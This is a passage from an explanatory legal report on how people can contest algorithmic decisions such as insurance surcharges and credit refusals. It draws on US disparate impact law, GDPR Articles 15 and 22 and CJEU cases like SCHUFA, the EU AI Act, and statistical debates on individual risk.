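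None of this repeals Title VII. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that workers can still sue, and Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can reverse the opinion. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in reply to the opinion that the department misdescribes how the standard of proof works, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

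Credit law has changed in the same way. Under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule in effect since July 21, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides no disparate impact liability, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) notes that disparate impact liability still existed under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws when the bureau issued the rule in April. Illinois, for instance, forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected class.

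Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, which appear to be the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that in December the EEOC voted 2-1 to stop requiring employers to report their workers' race and sex, a requirement in place since 1966. Kim and Eisler had proposed that reporting system as the model for algorithms. A US claimant should now plan on a private lawsuit or a state agency, and expect to gather the statistics herself.

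### When no protected group does worse

Kim and Eisler limit their argument to "directional disparities between protected groups", which excludes the cases this report is mainly about. The lender's two equally accurate models treat men and women identically but approve different people. If the models also treat ethnic groups identically, a claimant who uses Kim and Eisler's method of comparing results by group finds no disparity. Her claim fails at the first step, so the lender never has to explain why it needed the model it chose or why it rejected the other one.

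The lender could still rerun the model with one applicant's details changed, or run the second model on her file, but disparate impact law gives the applicant no way to make it do either. The consistency of algorithms also helps groups more than individuals. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that a language model may give different answers to the same input, but reply that its average results stay stable. That is enough for a group claim, but an applicant whose résumé passes on one run and fails on the next may still lose the job by chance.

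Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that discrimination law should protect people in this position. She writes that companies now use groups that are easy to understand but have no legal protection, such as dog owners, video gamers and single parents. They also use groups that make no sense to a human observer, because a model builds them from mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels in a picture. Discrimination law helps members of these groups only if they can tie their group to a protected one, and Wachter says they rarely can in practice.

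This premise is more convincing for mouse movements than for two of her other examples, single parents and poor people. Most single parents are women, and income often correlates with ethnicity.

Wachter then asks whether an algorithmic group could itself become a protected ground. She finds four reasons for protecting a trait: people can't change it or shouldn't have to, it is irrelevant to merit, people with it have suffered oppression or stigma, or it is socially salient, meaning others recognise it as part of who someone is. Algorithmic groups usually fail most of these tests, and the EU's Court of Justice has long resisted adding new grounds.

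More abstract accounts of discrimination don't help either. On one account, discrimination is wrong because the discriminator regards one group as worth less than another, but an insurer that sorts people by mouse movements need not believe that about any group. On another, the law should even out the differences between groups, but it may be impossible to show that an algorithmic group has suffered oppression, or which group does better.

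Wachter therefore turns to what the members lose. She finds that theories of discrimination law, despite many disagreements, share a commitment to basic freedoms and access to goods and services, which people need to direct their own lives. Someone who can't get a loan loses the same access whether the lender used her ethnicity or her browsing history.

Wachter's last premise is that algorithmic categories are immutable in practice, which she calls artificial immutability. People can't leave a category if they don't know it exists, can't understand it, or find that it has changed by the time they adapt. She traces this immutability to five sources: opacity, vagueness, instability, involuntariness and invisibility, and the lack of a social concept for the group. She concludes that the law should pay more attention to whether people can control the criteria used to judge them.

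Wachter's theory of artificial immutability fits some features better than others. The driver can see that she brakes hard and can try to stop. The nurse knows that she drives at night but can't easily change it, which looks more like an ordinary lack of choice than artificial immutability. The theory fits best where an insurer combines dozens of signals into a score that nobody can explain to the customer. Even there, disclosure might remove much of the problem without any change to discrimination law. Unlike ethnicity, an algorithmic category may also stop applying when the customer changes insurer, unless the whole industry buys scores from the same data broker.

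Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that scholars often reject immutability as the basis for choosing protected grounds, and usually prefer to ask whether a trait is irrelevant to the decision or whether a group needs protection. A theory based on control may therefore rely on one of the weaker justifications for existing law. No court has to accept it, so a claimant should treat it as an argument for changing or reinterpreting the law.

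Mann and Matzner reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They use the term "emergent discrimination" for disadvantage that arises from complex combinations of data, including combinations that mean nothing to a human. Their example is a system that consistently disadvantages people with a certain browsing history, make of computer and taste in bands. They argue that discrimination law has never been only about errors, because it sometimes requires people to ignore real differences. This is their response to the objection that the system only tracks real differences and that anyone it misjudges has suffered an individual error.

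That is a good answer to an insurer whose only defence is accuracy, but it leaves open which differences to ignore. Mann and Matzner recognise this and suggest looking at the social position of the people in a category and at whether the category exposes them to suspicion, as when the same travellers are repeatedly picked for extra screening. This helps a regulator decide where to look, but a judge would struggle to apply it to a 360-euro surcharge.

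### Would an open list make every distinction a lawsuit?

Some discrimination laws already cover more than a fixed set of traits. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguish three approaches. A closed list, as in the EU directives, names every protected ground. A fully open provision, such as Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, names no grounds and provides that everyone is equal before the law. A semi-closed list gives examples and leaves room for more. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" sex, race or property "or other status", and Article 21 of the Charter has similar wording.

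These provisions are of limited use to the driver. The European Court of Human Rights interprets "other status" in light of the listed examples, so the term doesn't cover every distinction. The nurse could argue that a penalty for night work resembles one for social origin or property, but someone with a letter in his house number would find that harder to argue. Article 14 also applies only in connection with another Convention right, and a complaint to the Court must be against a state. Article 21 applies only where EU law is being implemented. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore want national legislators to adopt a general clause that people can use directly against companies, with a semi-closed list of grounds and an open set of possible justifications.

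One worry is that customers would sue over everything, because any detailed pricing model treats almost every customer differently from someone else. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius share this concern about fully open lists of protected grounds, which could fill the courts with cases about slightly different taxes on different cars and leave companies unsure what they may do. Their proposal, a semi-closed list, doesn't entirely remove this risk, since they also say that a company must be able to justify every distinction its AI draws. But under a semi-closed list, the more a ground resembles the listed ones, the better the company's reasons must be.

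A closed list doesn't prevent the problem either. Heriot argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* that almost any job qualification employers use has a disparate impact on some group. If she is right, the number of possible claims is already enormous, and the standard of justification is the main limit on them. An open list would let people challenge many more distinctions, but a company with a good reason would still win, and few people would go to court alone over 360 euros. The more serious drawback is uncertainty, because a company could not know beforehand which reasons a judge would accept.

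It is also unclear how much an open list would help someone whom an accurate model misjudges. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that a reliable customer in the high-deposit group could complain that the electricity company treats unequal cases equally, because it charges her the same deposit as people who will disappear without paying. But 95 percent of the group could make the same complaint. Unless the court forbids the company to use the prediction at all, she would still need evidence that distinguishes her from the rest of the group.

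## Using data protection law to see and contest a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over data about them, whatever group they belong to. The hypothetical driver can use it even if her insurer's surcharge falls equally on both sexes and every ethnic group. She first asks for her data and an explanation of her score. She can then demand that a person review the surcharge if she shows that it is an automated decision of the kind Article 22 restricts. She should make this argument in her first letter, because the insurer's clearest duty to explain the score also depends on Article 22 applying.

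### Requesting the data and an explanation

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a company whether it is processing personal data about them and get a copy, without giving a reason. In *FT*, a 2023 case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a patient could have a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. The company normally has a month to answer and can take two more months if the request is complex.

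The driver should ask for the trip log, the features the insurer calculated from it and the score of 9 percent. If the log counts bus journeys as her own driving, these records may be all she needs, since Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected.

For automated decisions, Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what this means is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had assessed her. The company went to court and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

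The agency had told CK very little. It sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated that she had very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling.

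CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she would need to know. The expert said she would need her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answers. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

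Instead of adopting the expert's list, the CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because CK could not be expected to follow them. The system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. The agency also had to explain why the profile behind the refusal differed from the score it had sent her.

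For the driver, such an explanation might be that her estimated risk would have been 7.6 percent, and her premium 900 euros, if she had made half as many trips after midnight. From this, the nurse on night shifts would learn which feature to challenge. But it would not show that the app had recorded someone else's hard braking, the weakness Huang and Grote found in explanations of this kind. The CJEU treats checking the data as a separate matter, covered by the general right to a copy, so she should ask for a copy of her data as well as an explanation. The right to an explanation covers only the procedure the insurer applied, so the insurer does not have to say what another equally accurate model would have predicted for her.

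Austrian law denied access, as a rule, wherever it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot settle the question in advance. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which, rather than the company, then weighs the interests and decides how much the claimant may see. She may still see only part of the material, and the judge may need a technical expert, as the Vienna court did. The same procedure could give a court access to other customers' scores, which she would need in order to show that the insurer treated similar people differently.

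The CJEU ruled more than five years after the federal court had decided in CK's favour, and her case then went back to the Vienna court. Few people would litigate that long over a phone contract, but the CJEU's interpretation binds other courts in the EU, so the driver can cite it in a letter without bringing a lawsuit like CK's.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly". Such processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour or reliability.

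Companies often divide this work, which makes it unclear who made the decision. In the CJEU's *Case C-634/21* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency, a lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving a negative assessment from the agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

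On that view, OQ could not have got a full explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but had made no decision, and the lender that had made the decision generally would not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused almost every loan application from consumers whose scores were too low.

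The ruling depends heavily on that finding. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description when it treated the score as a decision. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's own refusal. A claimant therefore needs evidence about how lenders or insurers use a score. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, the score probably determines the outcome. If it refuses only 60, its staff are evidently considering other factors, and the applicant has a weaker case against the agency.

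The same reasoning could apply to a data broker that turns driving records into a risk score for insurers. It would be harder to apply to a broker that only passes on a list of trips and hard-braking events, because the insurer would then make the prediction itself.

### A human who only confirms the score

If the driver's insurer adds the surcharge by software without human review, the decision is plainly automated. It may still count as automated if an underwriter just clicks "approve" on each surcharge. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It held that the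 decisions were automated because the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

*SCHUFA* also gives the driver some support. *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a Law360 commentary, reads the ruling as covering banks whose staff take part in a decision but follow the score almost every time. But the CJEU did not rule on how much a human must contribute. It found that SCHUFA produced the score automatically, then asked how strongly banks relied on it. It was also worried about a gap in protection when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. An insurer that both calculates the score and sets the premium could argue that no such gap exists in its case, and that its score is only preparation for the underwriter's decision. The driver can reply that the court defined "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and that it wanted to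 stop companies from getting around Article 22. That seems the better reading, but the court has not applied it to a company that does both.

The driver should ask how many surcharges the underwriters changed last year, how long they spent on each case, and what they saw besides the score. If they approved 997 of 1,000 surcharges after a few seconds each, their involvement looks symbolic. A low rate of changes doesn't prove this by itself, since careful reviewers may agree with a good model. The evidence is stronger if the underwriters never saw any information that could have led them to disagree.

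### Whether a higher price is significant enough

The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, but it doesn't mention prices. Under the 2018 guidelines, a personalised price could be significant, for example if it is so high that it effectively bars someone from a product. Article 22 would probably apply to an insurer that quotes a premium no ordinary driver could pay, because the quote amounts to a refusal of insurance. It would almost certainly not apply to a shop that charges one customer 52 euros and another 50 for the same shoes.

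The driver's surcharge lies between these cases. At 30 euros a month, it is three times the price of the phone contract that CK lost, but she still has her insurance, while CK lost the whole service. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the questions put to the CJEU in CK's case were based on the assumption that there was an automated decision within Article 22, so the court did not have to consider whether missing out on a 10-euro contract was significant.

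Her best argument is that the law requires her to have car insurance and that a nurse who finishes work at three in the morning may have no way to get home except by car. If other insurers use similar data and quote similar premiums, she can't avoid the loss by switching. The insurer will answer that she can afford 1,260 euros and that a competitor would charge her less. Quotes from several companies would be useful evidence, although low ones would help the insurer. If 180 euros of the surcharge were demand-based, the insurer could say that she can avoid that part just by comparing offers.

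If a court finds that the price does not significantly affect the driver, she keeps her right to a copy of her data, including the score. But she loses the right to human review, and her claim to an explanation of the model becomes much weaker. Article 15 requires such an explanation "at least" for Article 22 decisions, so she could still argue that it covers other decisions too.

### The exceptions an insurer can use

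*SCHUFA* also established that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person never objects. A company can make one only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The driver can ask her insurer which exception it relies on.

The insurer will probably choose the contract. An insurer with 10,000 customers can plausibly say that it needs software to calculate premiums, but its need for this particular surcharge is less obvious, especially if it insures other people without recording their trips. Consent is a weaker basis if the driver only accepted the app's terms. She may have agreed to let the insurer record her driving without explicitly agreeing to let a program decide what to charge her.

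If no exception applies, the surcharge is unlawful and she doesn't have to prove that the prediction is wrong. Otherwise, she has to rely on the safeguards.

### Asking a person to review the decision

When a company relies on the contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view, and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions must provide these rights too. The regulation doesn't explain what any of them involves, so the company has a lot of freedom in how it handles the review.

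The biggest gap is the standard of review. One reviewer might only check that the software applied the 8 percent threshold correctly, and the driver would lose. Another might consider her evidence about the badly designed junction and set the score aside. Article 22 doesn't clearly require the second kind of review. The CJEU held in CK's case that the purpose of an explanation is to let people contest a decision effectively, and it would make little sense to explain to the driver how the model produced her score and then refuse to consider her response. But this argument rests on the rule's purpose and doesn't settle how strong her evidence has to be.

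The reviewer can also be an employee of the insurer, since the article refers to intervention "on the part of the controller", the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. The article doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the team that built the model. It doesn't expressly require written reasons either, although a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, mentions an explanation of the decision reached after the assessment. The driver should cite the recital and ask for reasons, because they would help her if she has to take the dispute further.

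The GDPR gives the insurer a month to tell her what it has done about her request, or three months in complex cases. It sets no separate deadline for finishing the review and doesn't suspend the surcharge in the meantime. If she waits three months, she will have paid another 90 euros. Article 22 doesn't provide for an automatic refund, so she should ask explicitly for repayment from the date of the increase.

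If the insurer refuses, the driver can complain to the data protection authority without paying a lawyer. This can be slow. OQ complained to the authority in the German state of Hesse in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. But the CJEU confirmed that courts must review such a rejection in full, so they can correct an authority's legal mistakes even though it has discretion. The driver can also sue the insurer directly and claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR, or ask an association to represent her.

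### Can a person correct an inference?

An inference is something a company works out about a person from other data. The driver's trips are recorded facts, but her 9 percent risk is an inference. Article 16 allows people to correct inaccurate personal data, but it isn't clear what that means for an estimate. For example, a year without an accident wouldn't show that 9 percent was wrong.

The closest guidance comes from *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam. The CJEU held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. The candidate could use the right to correction if, for example, someone had mixed up the scripts or the comments did not accurately record what the examiner thought, but he could not use it to improve his answers after the exam.

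By analogy, the driver should be able to have her score corrected if the insurer confused her with someone else or calculated it from bus journeys. She has a much weaker claim if the insurer applied its method correctly and she objects to the method itself. She can also cite the GDPR's recitals, which call for appropriate statistical procedures and a low risk of error. The CJEU drew on them in *SCHUFA* when it described what national laws authorising automated decisions must require. The GDPR contains no clear right to a sound prediction, but the recitals give her some basis for challenging a careless method.

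In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, both then at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that data protection law gives people the most control over the data they provide and the least over what companies infer from it, although the inferences often do more harm. Their proposed right covers high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that a company uses for important decisions even though they are hard to verify.

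Before using such an inference, a company would have to justify three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for drawing it
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this kind of decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable. The nurse could argue that driving home from work is an unacceptable reason to charge someone more, even if it predicts accidents. The man whose insurer charges him more because his house number contains a letter could ask what that has to do with his driving. Neither would have to belong to a protected group or prove that the insurer had recorded a fact wrongly.

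A company could object that "acceptable" is too vague a standard. Kiviat's survey found that the public draws moral distinctions between kinds of data, but an insurer can't predict from that what a court will find acceptable. This problem would shrink as regulators published decisions on common features such as the time of day, but it would be harder to solve for a score made up of hundreds of weak signals.

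Another objection is that the right already exists. The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly, keep them accurate and collect no more than they need. A court could read most of the proposal into these principles, so the driver has good reason to cite them now. But a rule that makes the insurer justify the inference beforehand would help her more than a general duty of fairness, which leaves her to find the fault herself.

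The reliability test could also backfire, because an insurer might collect more data to prove that its predictions are good. And it would do little to help someone whom a reliable model misjudges. For example, the lender's two equally accurate models would both pass. The proposal is therefore more promising against irrelevant data and sloppy methods than against arbitrary predictions.

German law already contains a similar rule. The provision at issue in *SCHUFA* allows companies to use a score in deciding on a contract only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. It also bars scores based on addresses alone, which would prevent a lender from refusing everyone in a postcode solely because of where they live. But it requires only that the data predict the behaviour, not that using them be acceptable. The CJEU recorded the German court's serious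 doubts that the provision was compatible with the GDPR, partly because it regulates how companies use scores and not how they create them.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human makes the final decision. A person can ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This would help a loan applicant who can't rely on Article 22 of the GDPR because the bank can show that a human actually weighed the score.

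The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for recruitment, for assessing creditworthiness, and for pricing life and health insurance. It leaves out car insurance, so the driver can't use Article 86. It also leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, and Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Article 86 provides only an explanation, so a person who wants the decision reversed needs another legal basis.

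The start date for Article 86 became less certain in 2026, when the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems on the list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Member states confirmed the deal on May 13, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. A company would reply that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems. A claimant can make the request now, but may not get an enforceable answer before December 2027.

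### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a separate package that would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. It is not yet law. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary, describes the changes to Article 22 as refinements. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions.

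The Council, which represents the member states, soon moved away from this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have removed the change to the structure of Article 22. In April, the Council of the EU's note on the second draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the new text kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions.

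That draft did include a smaller change that would help companies, a recital clarifying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, the driver can argue that the insurer didn't need to automate the surcharge because an underwriter could have decided it. The recital would largely defeat that argument. She could still argue that the surcharge itself was unnecessary, and she would keep her right to human review.

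The package could also affect requests for data. The Commission wanted to treat requests as abusive when people use the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. This might have covered anyone who asks for a file to contest a price. The February draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would instead require the company to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. One of its examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. If a rule like this passes, the driver's request could be treated as abusive if she offered to drop it in return for a discount.

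The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Talks on a final text can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, and it had none by October 25, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Members of the Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June that a joint draft by two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions. Until the two institutions agree, claimants should rely on the current Article 22.

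### Rules in the UK and the United States

The UK has already changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, companies usually no longer need one of the three exceptions to make a significant automated decision. They face tighter limits if they use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British driver would therefore find it harder to argue that the surcharge was unlawful from the start, but would have much the same right to a review. If an underwriter had only clicked "approve", she could more easily argue that the decision was still automated, because the Act treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

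The United States has no general federal equivalent to the GDPR. California's privacy agency has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions. From January 1, 2027, these businesses must give notice beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result, and in many cases let people opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. The rules define human involvement more precisely than the GDPR does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and be able to change the decision. The rules cover loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, but the agency dropped insurance from the final version. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy rules.

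Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Legislators delayed it until June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It keeps the parts that matter most to a person with a bad result: notice of an adverse outcome, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review within limits.

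Older federal laws give Americans a more dependable starting point, the adverse action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that treats someone worse because of a report from a consumer reporting agency must name the agency. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the agency normally has to investigate within 30 days. Such a notice led Temieka Clay to her driving records.

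The Fair Credit Reporting Act is clearer than the GDPR about prices, because it expressly counts an increased insurance charge as an adverse action. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this includes the first price a new customer gets, but only if she would have paid less had the insurer ignored her credit report. The Act would probably not help the hypothetical driver if she lived in the United States, because her insurer collected the data through its own app and did not rely on a report from an agency. Even for customers the Act covers, the dispute procedure is designed to correct what is in the file, so a driver whose file is accurate can't use it to argue that the insurer drew the wrong conclusion.

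## Finding evidence that a prediction about one person is wrong

If an insurer tells a driver that she has a 30 percent risk of an accident this year, whether she has one won't show that the figure was wrong, because a single case can disprove only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. To challenge the figure, she has to find a fault in how the insurer arrived at it. It also isn't obvious that she has a single correct risk to compare it with.

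### Does one person have a risk of her own?

A statistician estimates a person's risk by counting how often the event happened among people who share certain features with that person. Those people are the reference class. Suppose a woman often drives after midnight, and 12 percent of drivers with that habit make a claim within a year, but only 6 percent of drivers of her age and annual mileage do. If her insurer adds a surcharge for risks above 8 percent, she pays it only if the insurer uses the first class, though both rates are correct.

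Looking only at drivers who fit both descriptions may leave too few to estimate her risk precisely. If there are 40 of them and three made a claim, the observed rate is 7.5 percent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent. Adding her car, postcode and job might leave a class that contains only her. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which class to use the reference class problem. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), Alan Hájek argued that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it.

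In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Dawid (2014) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent because she carried a faulty gene. Dawid accepts that the rate among women like her is extremely helpful, but asks whether it measures her own risk. It would do so only if that group were defined by everything relevant about her, or if her doctors knew nothing else that mattered, and neither condition is realistic.

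Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. Forecasts can still be tested in bulk, for example for calibration. If a forecaster passes many such tests, Dawid thinks others may have "some limited confidence" in the forecast for one person. But a forecast is valid only relative to the information behind it, and he argues that forecasters who have more detailed information should use it. That argument helps a claimant who has information the model didn't use.

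Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, answers Dawid's question by arguing that the 87 percent was Jolie's own risk but depended on her doctors' model, because every probability depends on which facts someone chooses and how they turn them into a number. Höltgen therefore sees no real problem in one person having several risks, and recommends choosing a method that is calibrated on the cases one cares about. On this view, the insurer doesn't have to find the driver's one true risk, but it also can't present the 9 percent as a fact about her that is independent of any model.

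Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that individual probabilities cannot be known but can be contested. Suppose the insurer's model puts the average risk of 2,000 night drivers at 12 percent and a critic's model puts it at 6 percent. The models predict 240 and 120 claims, so the parties can tell from the actual number that at least one model is wrong. They correct that model, which makes it more accurate, and look for another large group on which the two models disagree. Roth and colleagues prove that repeating this process soon produces two models that agree about almost everyone.

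The person who complains may be one of the few about whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues discuss such a person, whom they call Kasey, and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. But they suggest that, because few people are in his position, a decision maker could send these cases to experts or use whichever prediction is most favourable to the person.

Without such a procedure, models can disagree very widely about the same person. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. They varied the modelling method, the way of measuring the tumour, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients, then applied every model to the same 100 patients. Even with 10,000 training records per model, the middle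 95 percent of a patient's estimates spanned an average of 39 percentage points. When only the random sample varied, the span was 4 points, so collecting more records of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

Barreñada and colleagues still defend using such models, because a model can benefit patients overall without giving a reliable number for each of them. But they say it should inform a doctor's decision, not determine it. An insurer that adds a surcharge automatically can make the same argument about overall benefit, but it lets the model determine the decision.

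### Two ways a decision can be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision maker's own aims. They distinguish decisions that are wrong about the person's true state from decisions that are wrong about what the person's data warrant. They don't need to settle whether the driver has a risk of her own.

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. Ana's accurate data support an estimate of 70 percent, so the lender refuses her, but she would have repaid. The lender draws the right conclusion from her data but is wrong about whether she would repay. Ben's accurate data support an estimate of 90 percent, but the lender's model estimates 75 percent, so the lender refuses him too. He later loses his job and would have defaulted. The lender is right about the outcome only by luck, because Ben's data justified a loan.

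Freiesleben and colleagues call Ana's refusal normatively contestable and Ben's epistemically contestable. They also define two weaker findings, which concern people with similar data and not the person herself:

| What is wrong | Level | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision misjudges her true state | Normative contestability | Relevant facts the model never considered |
| The decision misjudges what her true data warrant | Epistemic contestability | Incorrect inputs, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
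| Some decision about a similar case is wrong | Somewhere contestability | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a sound intuition |
| Some estimate for a similar case is off | Somewhere inaccuracy | LIME, combined with a sound intuition |

The true-state standard fits loans better than insurance. A lender wants to avoid refusing anyone who will repay, but an insurer expects most of the drivers it surcharges to have no accident. A driver contesting a surcharge should therefore argue from what her data justify, or from what all the relevant facts would justify if the insurer had them.

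### What explanation methods can show

Counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors are common ways to explain an output without looking inside the model. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have reversed the decision. An analyst using LIME gives the model many slightly altered versions of the person's data and fits a simple formula to the results, which shows whether raising each feature pushes the estimate up or down. An anchor is a short rule, such as "more than ten trips after midnight a month", and the model almost always makes the same decision for similar cases that meet it.

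An explanation that conflicts with common sense can suggest that a model has made a mistake without showing which prediction is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344. The model would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 38 more. (The model was deliberately crude. It was right 68 percent of the time, slightly worse than approving everyone.) Two nearly identical applications should normally get the same answer, so the model is probably wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, not refusing the smaller one.

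A counterexample adapted from the same paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a single feature x, between 0 and 1, equals the true chance of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. Its model estimates this chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the lender refuses. If x had been 0.26, the estimate would have been 0.52 and the lender would have approved. The applicant can fairly say that such a small difference should not matter. But the true chances are 20 and 26 percent, so the lender should refuse in both cases, even though the explanation has exposed a real mistake in the model.

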